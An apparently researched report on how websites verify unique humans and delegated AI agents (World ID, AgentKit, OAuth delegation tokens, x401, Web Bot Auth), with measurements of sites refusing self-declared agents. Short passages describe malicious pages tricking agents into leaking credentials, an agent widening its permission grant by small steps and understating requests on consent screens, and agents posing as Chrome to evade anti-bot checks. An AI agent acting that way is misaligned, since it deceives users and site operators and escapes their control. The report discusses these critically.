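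A blind patient with a recent iPhone would find this check very easy because she wouldn't have to see, hear or drag anything. But the token would be the same if an agent were operating the phone while she slept. A remote agent using a browser in a data centre has no such phone, so the check doesn't help it.

In May 2021 Cloudflare proposed a "cryptographic attestation of personhood". The visitor plugs in a security key, a small device that people normally use to log in, and touches it. The key signs a message from the site, and a chain of digital certificates shows that a trusted manufacturer made the key. A key that reads fingerprints uses them only to unlock itself. Three months later Cloudflare described a version that hides the manufacturer's name as well. Sajka and colleagues liked the scheme because people could choose whichever key suited their disability.

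The scheme proves less than its name suggests. It shows the site only that a trusted key was present and that something touched it, and a cheap machine can press a button. The site can't use attestations to count people either. Manufacturers put the same certificate in large batches of keys so that sites can't use it to track an owner, which means that fifty attestations could come from fifty people or from one. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that phone numbers, email addresses and hardware keys are not scarce enough to show that each holder is a different person.

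### One credential per person

Adler and colleagues propose a personhood credential that is scarce because each issuer gives a person only one. The holder can use it at many sites, with a different pseudonym at each. The sites and the issuer cannot link these pseudonyms, even if they pool their records.

The proposal relies on the fact that AI systems in 2024 could not pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. AI may eventually break current cryptography, so an issuer should plan to replace its algorithms. The credential doesn't have to involve biometrics. For example, a state could give one to everyone with a tax number.

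World, formerly Worldcoin, enrols people by scanning their irises with the Orb, a device about the size of a football. According to the company's account in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb photographs the person's eyes and face, turns the iris pattern into a code, and checks that nobody with that code has enrolled before. It then encrypts the images and sends them to the person's phone.

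The person's app also holds a secret number. Worldcoin's developer documentation page *Zero Knowledge Proofs* explains that World adds a "commitment", a value that depends on the secret but doesn't reveal it, to a public list of verified people. When a site asks for proof, the app produces a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of cryptography that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. This proof shows that the app holds the secret behind one of the entries on the list, without revealing which one.

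This establishes that the holder has enrolled but not that she is new to this site. For that, the app computes a pseudonym:

pseudonym = H(secret, site, action)

H is a one-way function. It always gives the same output for the same inputs, but nobody can practically run it backwards. A person therefore has the same pseudonym every time she claims a ticket in the same giveaway. She has a different pseudonym at another site, and the two sites can't match them. The zero-knowledge proof also covers the calculation of the pseudonym, so she can't make up a new one.

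World calls the result a "nullifier". Worldcoin defines it as unique to a combination of user, app and action, and WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol* describes the same way of enforcing the limit. Both describe earlier versions of World ID. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that the version released in April 2026 made nullifiers single-use, to make tracking across sites harder, and replaced a credential tied to one device with an account that people can recover if they lose their phone.

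### Fifty agents and one free ticket

Suppose a theatre gives away tickets, one per person, and somebody sends 50 agents to collect them. If the theatre uses a CAPTCHA, each agent that passes gets a ticket. If the agents fail, their user can hire human solvers, who charge a fraction of a cent per CAPTCHA according to Adler and colleagues, so all 50 tickets would cost less than 50 cents.

If the theatre asks for a pseudonym instead, all 50 agents have to use their owner's one secret. The site and the action are also the same, so all 50 produce the same pseudonym. The theatre gives a ticket to the first agent and refuses the other 49, without having to decide whether any of them is human.

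| What the theatre asks for | What it receives | Tickets for one person |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | 50 correct answers | 50 |
| Device token | 50 valid tokens, unless someone rations them | Up to 50 |
| Security key | 50 attestations it can't tell apart | Up to 50 |
| Credential from one issuer | The same pseudonym 50 times | 1 |
| Credential from any of four issuers | Four pseudonyms | Up to 4 |

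The last row matters because Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each with its own limit of one per person. This loosens the overall limit, but a tout with four tickets is a much smaller problem than a tout with 50.

Some businesses already apply such limits to agents. Exa's *World AgentKit* explains that the search company gives each verified human 100 free requests a month, shared among all of that person's agents. Someone with 50 agents gets an average of two free requests per agent each month.

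Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans behind AI* describes a public demonstration that World ran with 500 "Human in the Loop" hats. Agents found the shop, applied a discount and placed the orders, and extra agents didn't entitle anyone to extra hats. In *I Bought a $100 Hat for $0*, a recipient describes getting a full discount and having the hat delivered to Kyoto. The proof was anonymous, but the shop presumably still needed a delivery address.

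The blind patient's clinic would gain less from such a credential. Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* distinguishes proving that a user is a unique human from proving that they are a specific person. The clinic has to know who the patient is before it can treat her, and it can already use her patient number to limit her to one appointment. Pseudonyms are more useful for giveaways, votes and forums, where the site needs to count people but has no good reason to know their names.

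### Lending the proof to an agent

World launched AgentKit in March 2026, describing it as "programmable proof of unique human" (quoted in Biometric Update, *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility*). A person who has enrolled at an Orb can register one or more agents under their World ID. A site can then confirm that a real, unique person is behind an agent without learning who that person is (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*).

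In setup instructions from Browserbase, a company that rents out remote browsers, the agent has a digital wallet that it can use to sign messages as well as to pay. Its owner registers the wallet's address once in AgentBook, a public record on World's blockchain that links addresses to verified humans. The agent then signs its requests with the wallet, and the site looks up the address in AgentBook.

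Unlike a security key in the patient's own laptop, this works from a remote computer, but it may reduce her privacy. If her agent uses the same address everywhere, sites could link her visits by sharing records, which World designed its pseudonyms to prevent. A separate address for each site would help.

World's chief product officer compared AgentKit to a power of attorney, according to The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity's AgentKit verifies humans in AI commerce*. The comparison overstates AgentKit's role, because a power of attorney also defines what the holder may do, while AgentKit's proof shows only that a person registered the agent. The proof would still be valid if the patient's agent booked the wrong day.

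There is little evidence of uptake so far. UC Today's *What If You Weren't Actually There?* cites company figures of more than 18 million people verified by Orb in 160 countries, up from 12 million a year earlier. These people have a World ID, but the figures don't show how many have lent one to an agent. The only public count of AgentKit purchases seems to be the 500 hats, which are a weak test of demand because the $100 hats were free. Unchained reports that World has since opened AgentKit to individuals, but most of the supported agents it names, such as Claude Code and Codex, are tools for programmers.

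Investors and large firms are more interested in World ID than the general public is. PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026) reports new funding in July to extend World ID to organisations, consumers and agents. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Zoom, Bain Capital and VanEck were adopting it in October to keep out malicious bots. People who have passed World's checks get a badge on Zoom calls. Yet Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World had struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up.

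Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it* reports that regulators in Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea have banned World or taken enforcement action against it. It also quotes Matt Moynahan, who thinks companies should examine World closely before adopting it. Unlike the regulators, Moynahan has a commercial interest, because he runs a firm that sells protection against deepfakes.

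### People who can't enrol

A credential that replaces every later puzzle could be a big improvement for disabled people, if they can get one. Biometric enrolment excludes some of them. Sajka and colleagues mention people who have no fingers and older people whose fingerprints have worn too smooth for a sensor. Irises are a particularly awkward choice for blind people, because some people are born without irises and some have artificial eyes. World doesn't seem to have published how often the Orb fails for them.

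Under section 5.3 of the European accessibility standard, EN 301 549, technology that relies on a single biometric doesn't qualify for public procurement, and American federal rules are similar. These rules cover public purchasing, so they don't by themselves stop a private shop from accepting only iris scans. Sajka and colleagues recommend letting people choose between unrelated biometrics, since someone who lacks one will probably have another.

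A choice of biometrics makes it harder to limit each person to one credential. If an issuer accepts either an iris or a fingerprint, it may not notice that the same person has enrolled once with each. But the theatre could tolerate some people getting two tickets, and accepting only irises would exclude people whose eyes the scanner can't read.

World's newer Selfie Check doesn't require the Orb's iris scan, but World offers it for less sensitive uses. Browserbase's instructions require people to verify with an Orb before registering an agent in AgentBook. Someone with two artificial eyes may therefore be unable to give an agent this proof, though they could be among the people who most need an agent.

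Identity documents would let that person in but exclude others. In The Block's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin unveils World ID protocol and SDK*, World's Tiago Sada argues that iris scanning is more inclusive because many people have no identity documents. He is right about them, and the W3C editors are right about people without usable biometrics. An ecosystem with some issuers that check documents and others that check biometrics would serve more people than one with only either kind.

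Travel is another barrier. The United States had only six places with an Orb in May 2025, according to Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025). World has expanded since, but a trip to a scanner is still harder for someone who can't drive or rarely leaves home. Adler and colleagues point out that an issuer can accept a passport instead of meeting people itself, because a passport shows that the holder once went through an in-person process. But they also want credentials to expire or require regular re-authentication, so a person who found enrolment difficult might have to repeat it.

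### Privacy, pressure, sale and control

The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* objects that people can replace a stolen password, or even a passport, but not an iris. It quotes Edward Snowden, who leaked details of American surveillance programmes, as saying "The human body is not a ticket-punch." World replies that it keeps no central database of individuals and can't read the encrypted records. Sada told Fortune, "Everything is open source and auditable."

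That reply is substantial, but it doesn't remove the whole risk. World has to compare each new iris code with the earlier ones, so those codes must still exist in some form, however well World protects them. An issuer that used tax numbers would avoid this problem because its register would contain only information the state already held. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that no credential prevents the ordinary tracking that sites do through browser settings.

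Pressure to enrol can come from poverty. Snow reports that World's early growth relied heavily on recruiting people in the Global South by offering cryptocurrency for a scan. Websites can also create pressure if enough of them refuse anyone without a credential. And a disabled person who needs a carer's help with their phone may not fully control what it is used to prove. Regular re-authentication, the usual defence against theft, shows that the right person is present but not that they are willing. Keeping another way into the site does more for someone under pressure, because they lose less by refusing.

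People may willingly sell the use of their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" wherever a site sets no limit on how often people can use a credential. Workers would verify accounts with their own credentials and hand the accounts over to software. To counter this, Adler and colleagues propose per-person limits and expiry dates. According to Dock's *Inside World ID*, World aims for a credential that people can't easily pass around and can share only by deliberate delegation.

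AgentKit weakens this protection because people can also use delegation to sell their verification. Someone could register a tout's agent under their own World ID, and the proof would look the same as if the agent were working for them. The limit would still raise the tout's costs, because to get 50 theatre tickets he would have to find 50 enrolled people and pay each of them enough to give up their own ticket. That probably protects a free ticket to a small theatre, but not a concert seat that resells for hundreds of dollars.

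Whoever issues the credentials could also gain a lot of power over who can use the web. Privacy Guides complains that World praises decentralisation while putting itself at the centre. Sam Altman co-founded World and runs OpenAI, so he stands to gain from selling both agents and the proof that a person is behind them. Adler and Hitzig, who advocate such credentials without endorsing a particular design, were at OpenAI when they wrote their paper.

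One proposed answer to the concentration of power is to have several independent issuers, so that a person refused by one can go to another. This works well if websites accept more than one issuer, but each extra issuer makes more work for the site and slightly loosens its limit per person. AgentKit doesn't yet offer that choice. To register an agent, a person has to go through one company and look into its scanner.

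## Showing what the user authorised the agent to do

A World ID proof can show a pharmacy that a unique person registered an agent, but not that anyone asked for a repeat prescription. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose that sites should be able to verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that the person permitted this particular action.

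*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that agents working through a browser often impersonate their users, and the site can't tell the agent from the user. The AppleVis user who typed a password into the chat let the agent do anything the account allowed, for as long as the password worked. The site's log would show only that the user had signed in.

### Permission without a password

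OAuth 2.0 is an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for giving one service limited access to an account on another. In a draft charter for its OAuth group, the IETF (2026) gives the example of a customer who lets a printing website fetch private pictures from a photo-sharing site. The printing website gets the pictures without receiving the password, and it can't take over the account.

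Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, apply the same procedure to agents:

1. The agent sends the user to an authorisation server, which manages permissions for the site.
2. The user signs in there and approves the access that the agent wants.
3. The server gives the agent a code.
4. The agent proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token.
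5. The agent attaches the token to its requests, and the site checks what the token permits.

The token has one field for the user and another for the agent, so the site can tell them apart. With OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth, a provider such as Google checks who the user is and issues a signed ID token that other sites can verify.

OAuth was designed for a person who consents on the spot to a single service. But an agent may keep working after the user has left, or pass part of the job to a second agent. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that using unmodified OAuth for agents leads either to impersonation or to keys that grant far too much access.

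### Three tokens

South and colleagues extend both standards, using three tokens:

- The user's ID token is the ordinary one from OpenID Connect.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can list its limits, such as being unable to process video.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, permits that agent to do certain things for that user. It contains a code calculated from each of the other two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different agent.

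The delegation token also has an expiry time or a web address where a site can check whether the user has revoked it. It can include another address where the site logs what the agent did.

Users would describe the permission in ordinary words, and a model would turn their description into exact rules, such as a list of permitted pages, for them to review. South and colleagues want conventional software to enforce the rules, because a model can misread a phrase like "sensitive data" and a malicious page can trick it. They acknowledge that users may miss mistakes in the translation, which seems much more likely with a page of rules than with a single rule.

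The agent-ID token draws on *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which proposes an identifier for each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one user's chat session. A signature that names only the developer would apply to every customer's agent, whereas an instance identifier would let a clinic block one faulty session and still serve everyone else. The identifier could also link to information such as the system's safety tests or past incidents.

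An identifier is useful only if attackers can't alter it, forge it or attach a genuine one to their own agent. Chan and colleagues propose digital signatures to prevent such tampering and misuse. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users.

Chan and colleagues also suggest letting AI systems skip CAPTCHAs if they present an ID, which sites could use to track and discourage abuse. This would help the blind patient, because her clinic could limit her agent without requiring a visual test. However, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments and think that systems without IDs should still have access to services. An ID also doesn't show what the user authorised the agent to do.

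### x401

In June 2026 a company called Proof announced x401, a protocol that lets a site ask an agent for proof about its user. According to *Introducing x401* (Buchner, 2026), the site answers the agent's first request with a list of what it needs, such as proof of age or membership. The agent gets the proof from the user's digital wallet, which holds signed credentials, and repeats its request.

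Buchner writes that the site then knows that a verified human authorised the action, the action is within the approved scope, and the user hasn't revoked the permission. The specification doesn't yet provide for all of this. Version 0.2.0 of Buchner and Agarwal's *x401* makes it optional to tie a proof to a particular agent, and leaves open how a user could let an agent answer these requests without approving each one. A site can ask for separate evidence of delegation, but x401 doesn't settle what form that evidence should take.

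The fallback may be the most useful part for disabled people. If an agent can't reach the wallet, it can send the user a link to a page where they approve the request in their own browser. They can use their own screen reader or switch device there, which is a big improvement on the remote browser that Tara couldn't operate.

### Drafts at the IETF

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and most of its drafts on agents are proposals from individuals. Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, think existing standards already cover most of what is needed. In their draft, a user's "yes" in the agent's chat window doesn't authorise anything until the authorisation server confirms it, for example by sending a notification to the user's phone. The language model must never have access to the agent's credentials, so that a malicious page can't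 trick the model into revealing them.

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a system in which each user chooses a "person server" to manage their agents. The server can issue a person token, which shows a site that it is dealing with the same person as before, and an authorisation token, which grants access. The two look so similar that Hardt warns sites to check the type, since a site that doesn't will treat a person token as granting access.

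An earlier proposal, *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath, 2025), would have named the agent in the request for consent. The later version (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) expired in February 2026. The OAuth group's draft charter now includes work on agents that act for users, so an official standard may follow.

### Payment mandates

A payment mandate is a signed instruction that sets out what an agent may buy. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent for this purpose. Both companies have contributed their work to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards.

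The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* treats them as a starting point that FIDO members will evaluate and develop, so neither is a finished FIDO standard. DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that Mastercard completed agent-led purchases in Australia and New Zealand in April 2026, but not whether those purchases used these mandates.

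A mandate could help a shop when a customer disputes a charge. It helps a pharmacy less, because the pharmacy also has to know that the patient wants this medicine. FIDO has a separate group on how agents prove their authority, and one of the group's chairs is from CVS Health, which runs pharmacies across the United States.

| Scheme | What it can prove | Who backs it | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|
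| OAuth 2.0 | The user approved certain access for this service or agent | The IETF | Widely, but many browser agents bypass it |
| Delegation token | A specific user gave a specific agent certain permissions | South and colleagues, mostly academics | A research proposal |
| AI identifier | Which session of an AI system made the request | Chan and colleagues, mostly academics | A research proposal |
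| x401 | The user holds the credential that the site asked for | Proof, with an editor from Circle and reviewers from OpenAI, Okta and Visa | In Proof's own digital ID, which Kinsel (2026), in *The Identity Infrastructure for the Internet*, calls the first live implementation |
| AAuth | The same person is behind the agent and, with a second token, has given permission | Hardt, of the company Hellō | An individual draft |
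| AP2 and Verifiable Intent | The user authorised a purchase | Google and Mastercard | FIDO is still developing the standards |

### One prescription, 24 hours

Suppose a man with a tremor can't reliably hit the small buttons on his pharmacy's website. He asks his agent to renew one prescription within the next 24 hours, then approves the grant on his phone. The grant below is invented. It follows South and colleagues' design but adds a rule that the agent can use it only once.

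| Field | What the grant contains | What the pharmacy checks |
|---|---|---|
| User | Patient 20714, linked to his ID token | His identity provider signed the ID token, and he has an account here |
| Agent | Session 8c41, linked to its agent-ID token | The request has a valid signature from this agent |
| Site | This pharmacy's website | The grant is for this pharmacy |
| Action | Renew prescription 5583, once | The request matches, and nobody has used the grant before |
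| Limits | Same medicine, dose and delivery address, for at most $20 | The order stays within all of these limits |
| Validity | 9:00 on Monday to 9:00 on Tuesday | The current time is between the two |
| Revocation | A web address for checking the grant's status | The patient hasn't withdrawn it |
| Reporting | A web address for the record | The address belongs to the service he chose |
| Signature | Made with a key on his phone | The key is his, and nobody has altered the grant |

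The agent submits the request at 10:15 on Monday. If every check succeeds, the pharmacy has little reason to add a CAPTCHA, because it knows which patient wants the medicine and how many orders the agent may place. The pharmacy still applies its usual medical rules, so if the prescription has no renewals left, a doctor has to approve another, whatever the patient has signed.

If a misleading page causes the agent to add a second medicine, the pharmacy refuses the addition. If the man changes his mind at 10:00 and revokes the grant, the pharmacy refuses the whole request. An expiry time doesn't limit repetition, so without the single-use rule, a faulty agent could submit the same renewal 20 times before Tuesday morning.

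These limits work only if the pharmacy enforces them. The signature on a mandate lets the site recognise when a request exceeds the mandate, but it can't stop an agent from making that request, although Proof advertises that an agent "cannot exceed" its signed mandate.

The pharmacy's record might read: Monday 10:15, grant 7f2e, patient 20714, agent session 8c41, renewal of prescription 5583, $12, all checks passed, order accepted. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) observe in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that existing logs often capture isolated events without showing who delegated what. With this record, the pharmacy can connect the order to the patient's permission.

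Agents change their signing keys often, so the pharmacy may be unable to verify an old signature. Hardt therefore advises sites that need lasting evidence to save the signed request, the key, the result of the check and a trusted timestamp. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging a token's identifier instead of the full token, which a thief might be able to reuse. The patient should also get a copy of the record, which would show what he approved but not whether he understood it.

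### Grants that are too broad

The man can limit the agent's permission to one prescription only if the pharmacy's system offers that choice. Kasselman and colleagues note that access tokens typically cover more than a single transaction needs. If the only option is "manage my prescriptions", he has to give the agent access to all of them or do the task himself.

Narrow grants also require more approvals. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people approve requests without reading them. Someone who finds each tap difficult has even more reason to choose a broad grant. A sensible compromise might be a grant that lasts six months but allows only one order a month, for one medicine, up to a fixed price.

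A grant can also become too broad gradually. Hardt describes an agent that gets approval for a modest task and then expands the grant in small steps that each seem harmless. He recommends showing the user everything they have already accepted whenever the agent asks for more. The agent also writes part of the explanation on the consent screen and may understate what it is requesting, so Hardt's draft requires the screen to distinguish the agent's description from the site's.

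### Consent screens and supporters

A consent screen can exclude people in the same ways as a CAPTCHA. The "Approve" button may be too small for the man to press, or the page may time out before he reaches it. If he asks the agent to press it for him, the grant shows only that the agent approved its own request.

Security measures can make this worse. Hardt's protocol cancels a pending request after a few wrong codes, to protect against guessing. If the man has to type the code himself, his tremor may cause enough errors to cancel the request. Kasselman and colleagues recommend signing in with a passkey, a credential stored on a device that people can often unlock with their face, a fingerprint or a PIN. This should suit him better, as long as he can choose how to unlock it.

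Some people need a relative or carer to explain the decision or press the button. Hardt's draft ties each agent to exactly one person, so that someone is accountable for everything it does. If the man's daughter approves the renewal on his phone, the record shows his consent but not her part in it. If she uses an agent tied to her own account, the pharmacy gets a request from someone who isn't the patient.

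An accurate grant would name both the father and the daughter and state whether she helped him decide or has legal authority to decide for him. South and colleagues' delegation token can hold such extra information, but they don't define a field for a supporter. Without an agreed field, pharmacies may not know how to interpret the information.

### What the grant reveals

The grant doesn't need to mention the man's tremor, because anyone might want help with a prescription. It could still reveal the tremor indirectly, for example if the agent-ID token describes a product made for people with limited hand control. Naming a medicine for Parkinson's disease would reveal even more, so the example uses a prescription number instead.

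The pharmacy already knows what he takes, but the company that manages his permissions may not. South and colleagues warn that OpenID providers could track an agent's activity across many services. Each authorisation request that Hardt's person server handles includes the site the agent is trying to use. Hardt recommends giving each site a different identifier for the user, but sites could still link visits by comparing the agent's signing key.

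South and colleagues discuss verifiable credentials as a more private alternative. These are signed statements that let a user disclose only the necessary parts, without a central provider handling every exchange. But if a site admits agents only for disabled customers, using an agent still reveals that the customer is disabled. The site can avoid this by accepting the same grants from everyone.

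### Sites that don't accept delegation

A grant is useless at a site that can't read it. The blind patient's clinic has a "verify you are human" box and nowhere to present a signed permission. South and colleagues suggest that sites use robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors, to direct agents to a separate entrance where they can show their credentials. A small clinic will probably depend on its booking software supplier to build that entrance.

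A site may understand what the user authorised and still refuse to allow it. For example, a signed copy of the customer's permission would not have answered Amazon's objection to Perplexity's Assistant.

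## How an agent identifies itself, and what that costs

A site has to identify an agent before it can consider what the user authorised. A declared agent identifies itself as software and names its operator. If the site can confirm this, the agent is a verified agent. Many sites refuse declared agents that offer no proof, even though they would have served the same software if it had identified itself as Chrome.

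The simplest way for an agent to identify itself is to put its name in the user-agent string. Anyone can send any name, so a ticket tout's program can call itself ChatGPT. A developer can back up the name by publishing the network addresses its agent uses, but *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains that this suits large companies best, because a block of addresses is expensive to buy and may have a bad reputation from its previous owner, while a rented cloud address is hard to tie to the company renting it.

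### Web Bot Auth

A draft by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google describes Web Bot Auth, a way for agents to sign their requests. The IETF's record shows that a working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026. It isn't yet a standard and may change.

The developer first creates a pair of keys. The private key makes signatures, and the developer keeps it secret. The public key lets anyone check those signatures but not make new ones. The developer publishes it in a key directory, a small file at a fixed place on its website.

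The agent then adds three headers, which are lines of information for the server, to each request. In this invented and simplified example, the blind patient's agent asks her clinic for its appointments page:

| Header | What it contains | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | helper.example | The developer's public keys are on this website |
| Signature-Input | Covers: the clinic's site name, the type of request, the page, and the Signature-Agent line | Changing any of these breaks the signature |
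| | Created 9:00:00, expires 9:01:00 | The signature is good for one minute |
| | Key: ba3e64 | Which of the developer's keys to use |
| | Tag: web-bot-auth | What the signature is for |
| Signature | A long string of characters | The result of signing all of the above with the private key |

The clinic's server, or the CDN in front of it, downloads the directory from helper.example, finds the key labelled ba3e64 and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the directory for later visits. The developer doesn't need an account or any earlier contact with the clinic. The developer can also replace its keys without losing its reputation, because the clinic identifies it by the directory's address.

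The clinic has to record where it found each key. Otherwise a tout could publish a key in his own directory, wait for the clinic to store it, then use it to sign a request that names helper.example. A server that checked only whether the key was stored would attribute the request to the wrong developer. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to check the address and the key together.

Reuse is harder to prevent. The draft requires a signature to cover the site's name but only recommends covering the page and the type of request. Someone who obtains a signature that omits the page and request type can attach it to any other request to the same site until it expires. The draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. In *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth*, Singh (2026) sets signatures to expire after 60 seconds and reports finding no verifier that checks for reuse. Patton, of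 Cloudflare, has asked for feedback on a proposal to tie each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, which would make a copied signature useless on any other connection.

### What the signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone with the developer's private key signed the listed parts of a request. As Meunier and Major state, it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Some companies that sell agent services promise more. Browserbase, for example, says Web Bot Auth will let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents. Browserbase may have good reasons to trust its customers, but the signature proves only that Browserbase made the assertion.

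The signature also doesn't identify the user. The clinic sees the same name for the blind patient as for everyone else whose agent comes from that developer. If it allows ten bookings an hour under each name, the eleventh patient can't book that hour, and one fast hoarder could take all ten slots. To limit bookings per patient, the clinic also needs each patient's number or a delegation credential.

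The signature also doesn't normally cover what the agent types into a form. A developer can add a digest, a short code calculated from the contents, and sign that too, but the draft doesn't require it. Without a signed digest, the clinic can't use the signature to show that the agent submitted a particular answer about the patient's symptoms.

Remote browsers further complicate identification because one company may run the agent and another the browser. The draft lets both sign the same request. The signatures show that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent's operator had authorised the browser to act for it.

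### Who signs and who checks

OpenAI's cloud browser signs its requests. According to OpenAI's instructions for site owners, Akamai, a large CDN, checks the signatures automatically and still lists the browser under its old name, ChatGPT Agent. Cloudflare lists it as a "signed agent". Being recognised doesn't guarantee entry. Under the Akamai instructions, the site owner creates a category for the browser and sets it to "Allow".

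Amazon's cloud business rents browsers for agents to developers through a service called AgentCore, and these browsers identify themselves. Cloudflare has said it needed a way to register the public keys of AgentCore's many customers, and noted that the method "does not identify individual users". Amazon also has a stake in this issue as a retailer, and has complained that Perplexity's and Meta's assistants don't identify themselves.

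Cloudflare's announcement of signed agents also included support from Browserbase and Block, which makes the open-source agent Goose. A Block engineer quoted by Lee said that Web Bot Auth lets other sites trust Goose, which Block designed to run on the user's own computer.

In July 2026 Singh reported that at least one major verifier accepted the Signature-Agent header only in an older format. The draft version adopted in September requires agents to send the newer format. Unless that verifier has since changed, an agent that follows the draft will fail its check.

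### What agents disclose in practice

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, of which only ChatGPT agent signed its requests. The 30 included 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

| What the index found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
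| A stable name and published network addresses | 7 |
| A browser-like name, with a home or local network address | 6 |
| No clear statement on robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or methods of web access | 16 |

Staufer and colleagues conclude that most agents don't disclose by default that they are AI. Their evidence is a little weaker than this conclusion suggests, because they relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, only four of whom sent substantive comments, and didn't test how agents behaved. Some of the 21 agents may disclose that they are AI even though their developers haven't documented it. Many of the gaps also concern business platforms, which usually leave disclosure to the customer and may reach the web through another company's service.

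The finding about the six agents with browser-like names is clearer, because their documentation describes what they do. A Chrome-like name isn't always a disguise, since many agents run a version of Chrome, and Meunier and Major note that an agent may need to present itself as Chrome for pages to display properly. Such an agent could keep the browser's name and still identify itself with a signature. But some developers don't want sites to recognise their agents. Browser Use, for example, advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

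A disabled user choosing among the 16 agents without a clear statement can't find out in advance whether an agent will answer a CAPTCHA, hand it over or give up.

### Refused under its own name

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) measured how much access an agent loses by declaring itself without proof. The study's system, PARALLAX, visited popular websites as Chrome and under 15 other identities. All but one, which asked for pages in a different format, differed from Chrome only in the user-agent string. The software, network address and connection setup stayed the same.

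Sites sometimes fail for unrelated reasons, and their pages change from minute to minute. PARALLAX therefore visited each page as Chrome before and after trying the other identities, and once more at a random point in between. It counted a refusal only if all three Chrome visits succeeded. It started from a list of the 10,000 most popular domains in October 2026 and got usable results for 4,705 distinct sites.

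| Name the visitor gave | Sites that refused it |
|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% |
| ClaudeBot, which collects training data | 27.8% |

OpenAI's software identifies itself as ChatGPT-User when it fetches a page at a user's request. When sites refused a visitor with an AI name, they did so again four or five days later in 98.6% of cases, so the refusals weren't temporary faults. The refusal rate varied with the connection. The figures in the table come from a university network, while 16% of sites refused ChatGPT-User from a home connection and 12% did from an Australian data centre. The home and data centre tests covered fewer sites and only their home pages, which may explain part of the difference.

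The main test used simple software that doesn't run a page's scripts, and some sites refuse such software regardless of the name it sends. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 1,028 sites with a full browser, Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. When they changed only the browser's name to ChatGPT-User, 19.3% of the sites refused it.

Sites have a reasonable motive for this. Chen and colleagues' visitor wasn't really ChatGPT, and the sites couldn't tell whether it was an honest agent or a scraper using a well-known name. Googlebot's row supports this explanation, because most sites want Google's crawler to visit and have long blocked visitors that impersonate it.

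To test the explanation, the team asked Anthropic's Claude product to fetch 180 pages whose sites had blocked the team's imitation of it. Both identified themselves as Claude-User, but Anthropic's requests came from an address the company publishes. The real fetcher received 77% of the pages. It skipped another 14% because of robots.txt or another opt-out, and the sites blocked only 2%.

This is good evidence that many sites accept a name they can verify, though it concerns only one company's fetcher. That fetcher also used different software from the imitation, so its address may not be the only reason sites let it in. Chen and colleagues recommend signed requests as the remedy, but they didn't test them, so their results don't show that a signature would work as well as a published address.

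A developer without a recognised address or signature therefore has a strong incentive to lie about what its agent is. In the smaller test, which used a full browser as its baseline, simple software avoided 61% of the refusals it had met under an AI name by calling itself Chrome. Making that change would help the developer's users today, but sites would find it harder to tell honest agents from bad ones and might tighten their checks for everyone. The false name would also weaken a disabled customer's position in a legal dispute.

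### The pages that PARALLAX didn't try

Chen and colleagues left out login pages, shopping carts and search pages, and they never filled in a form or answered a challenge, so their figures don't show how often a declared agent can complete a booking. A site might let an agent read its home page but block it at the booking form. It might also allow more from an agent whose user has signed in, because it can then hold an account responsible.

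Refusal rates also vary by type of site. About 29% of the 66 popular health sites refused the AI fetchers that act on a user's request, compared with 6% of 50 less popular health sites. The blind patient's clinic is probably more like the less popular sites, but both samples are small. Of all the less popular sites, including those outside health, 8% to 11% refused each of these fetchers.

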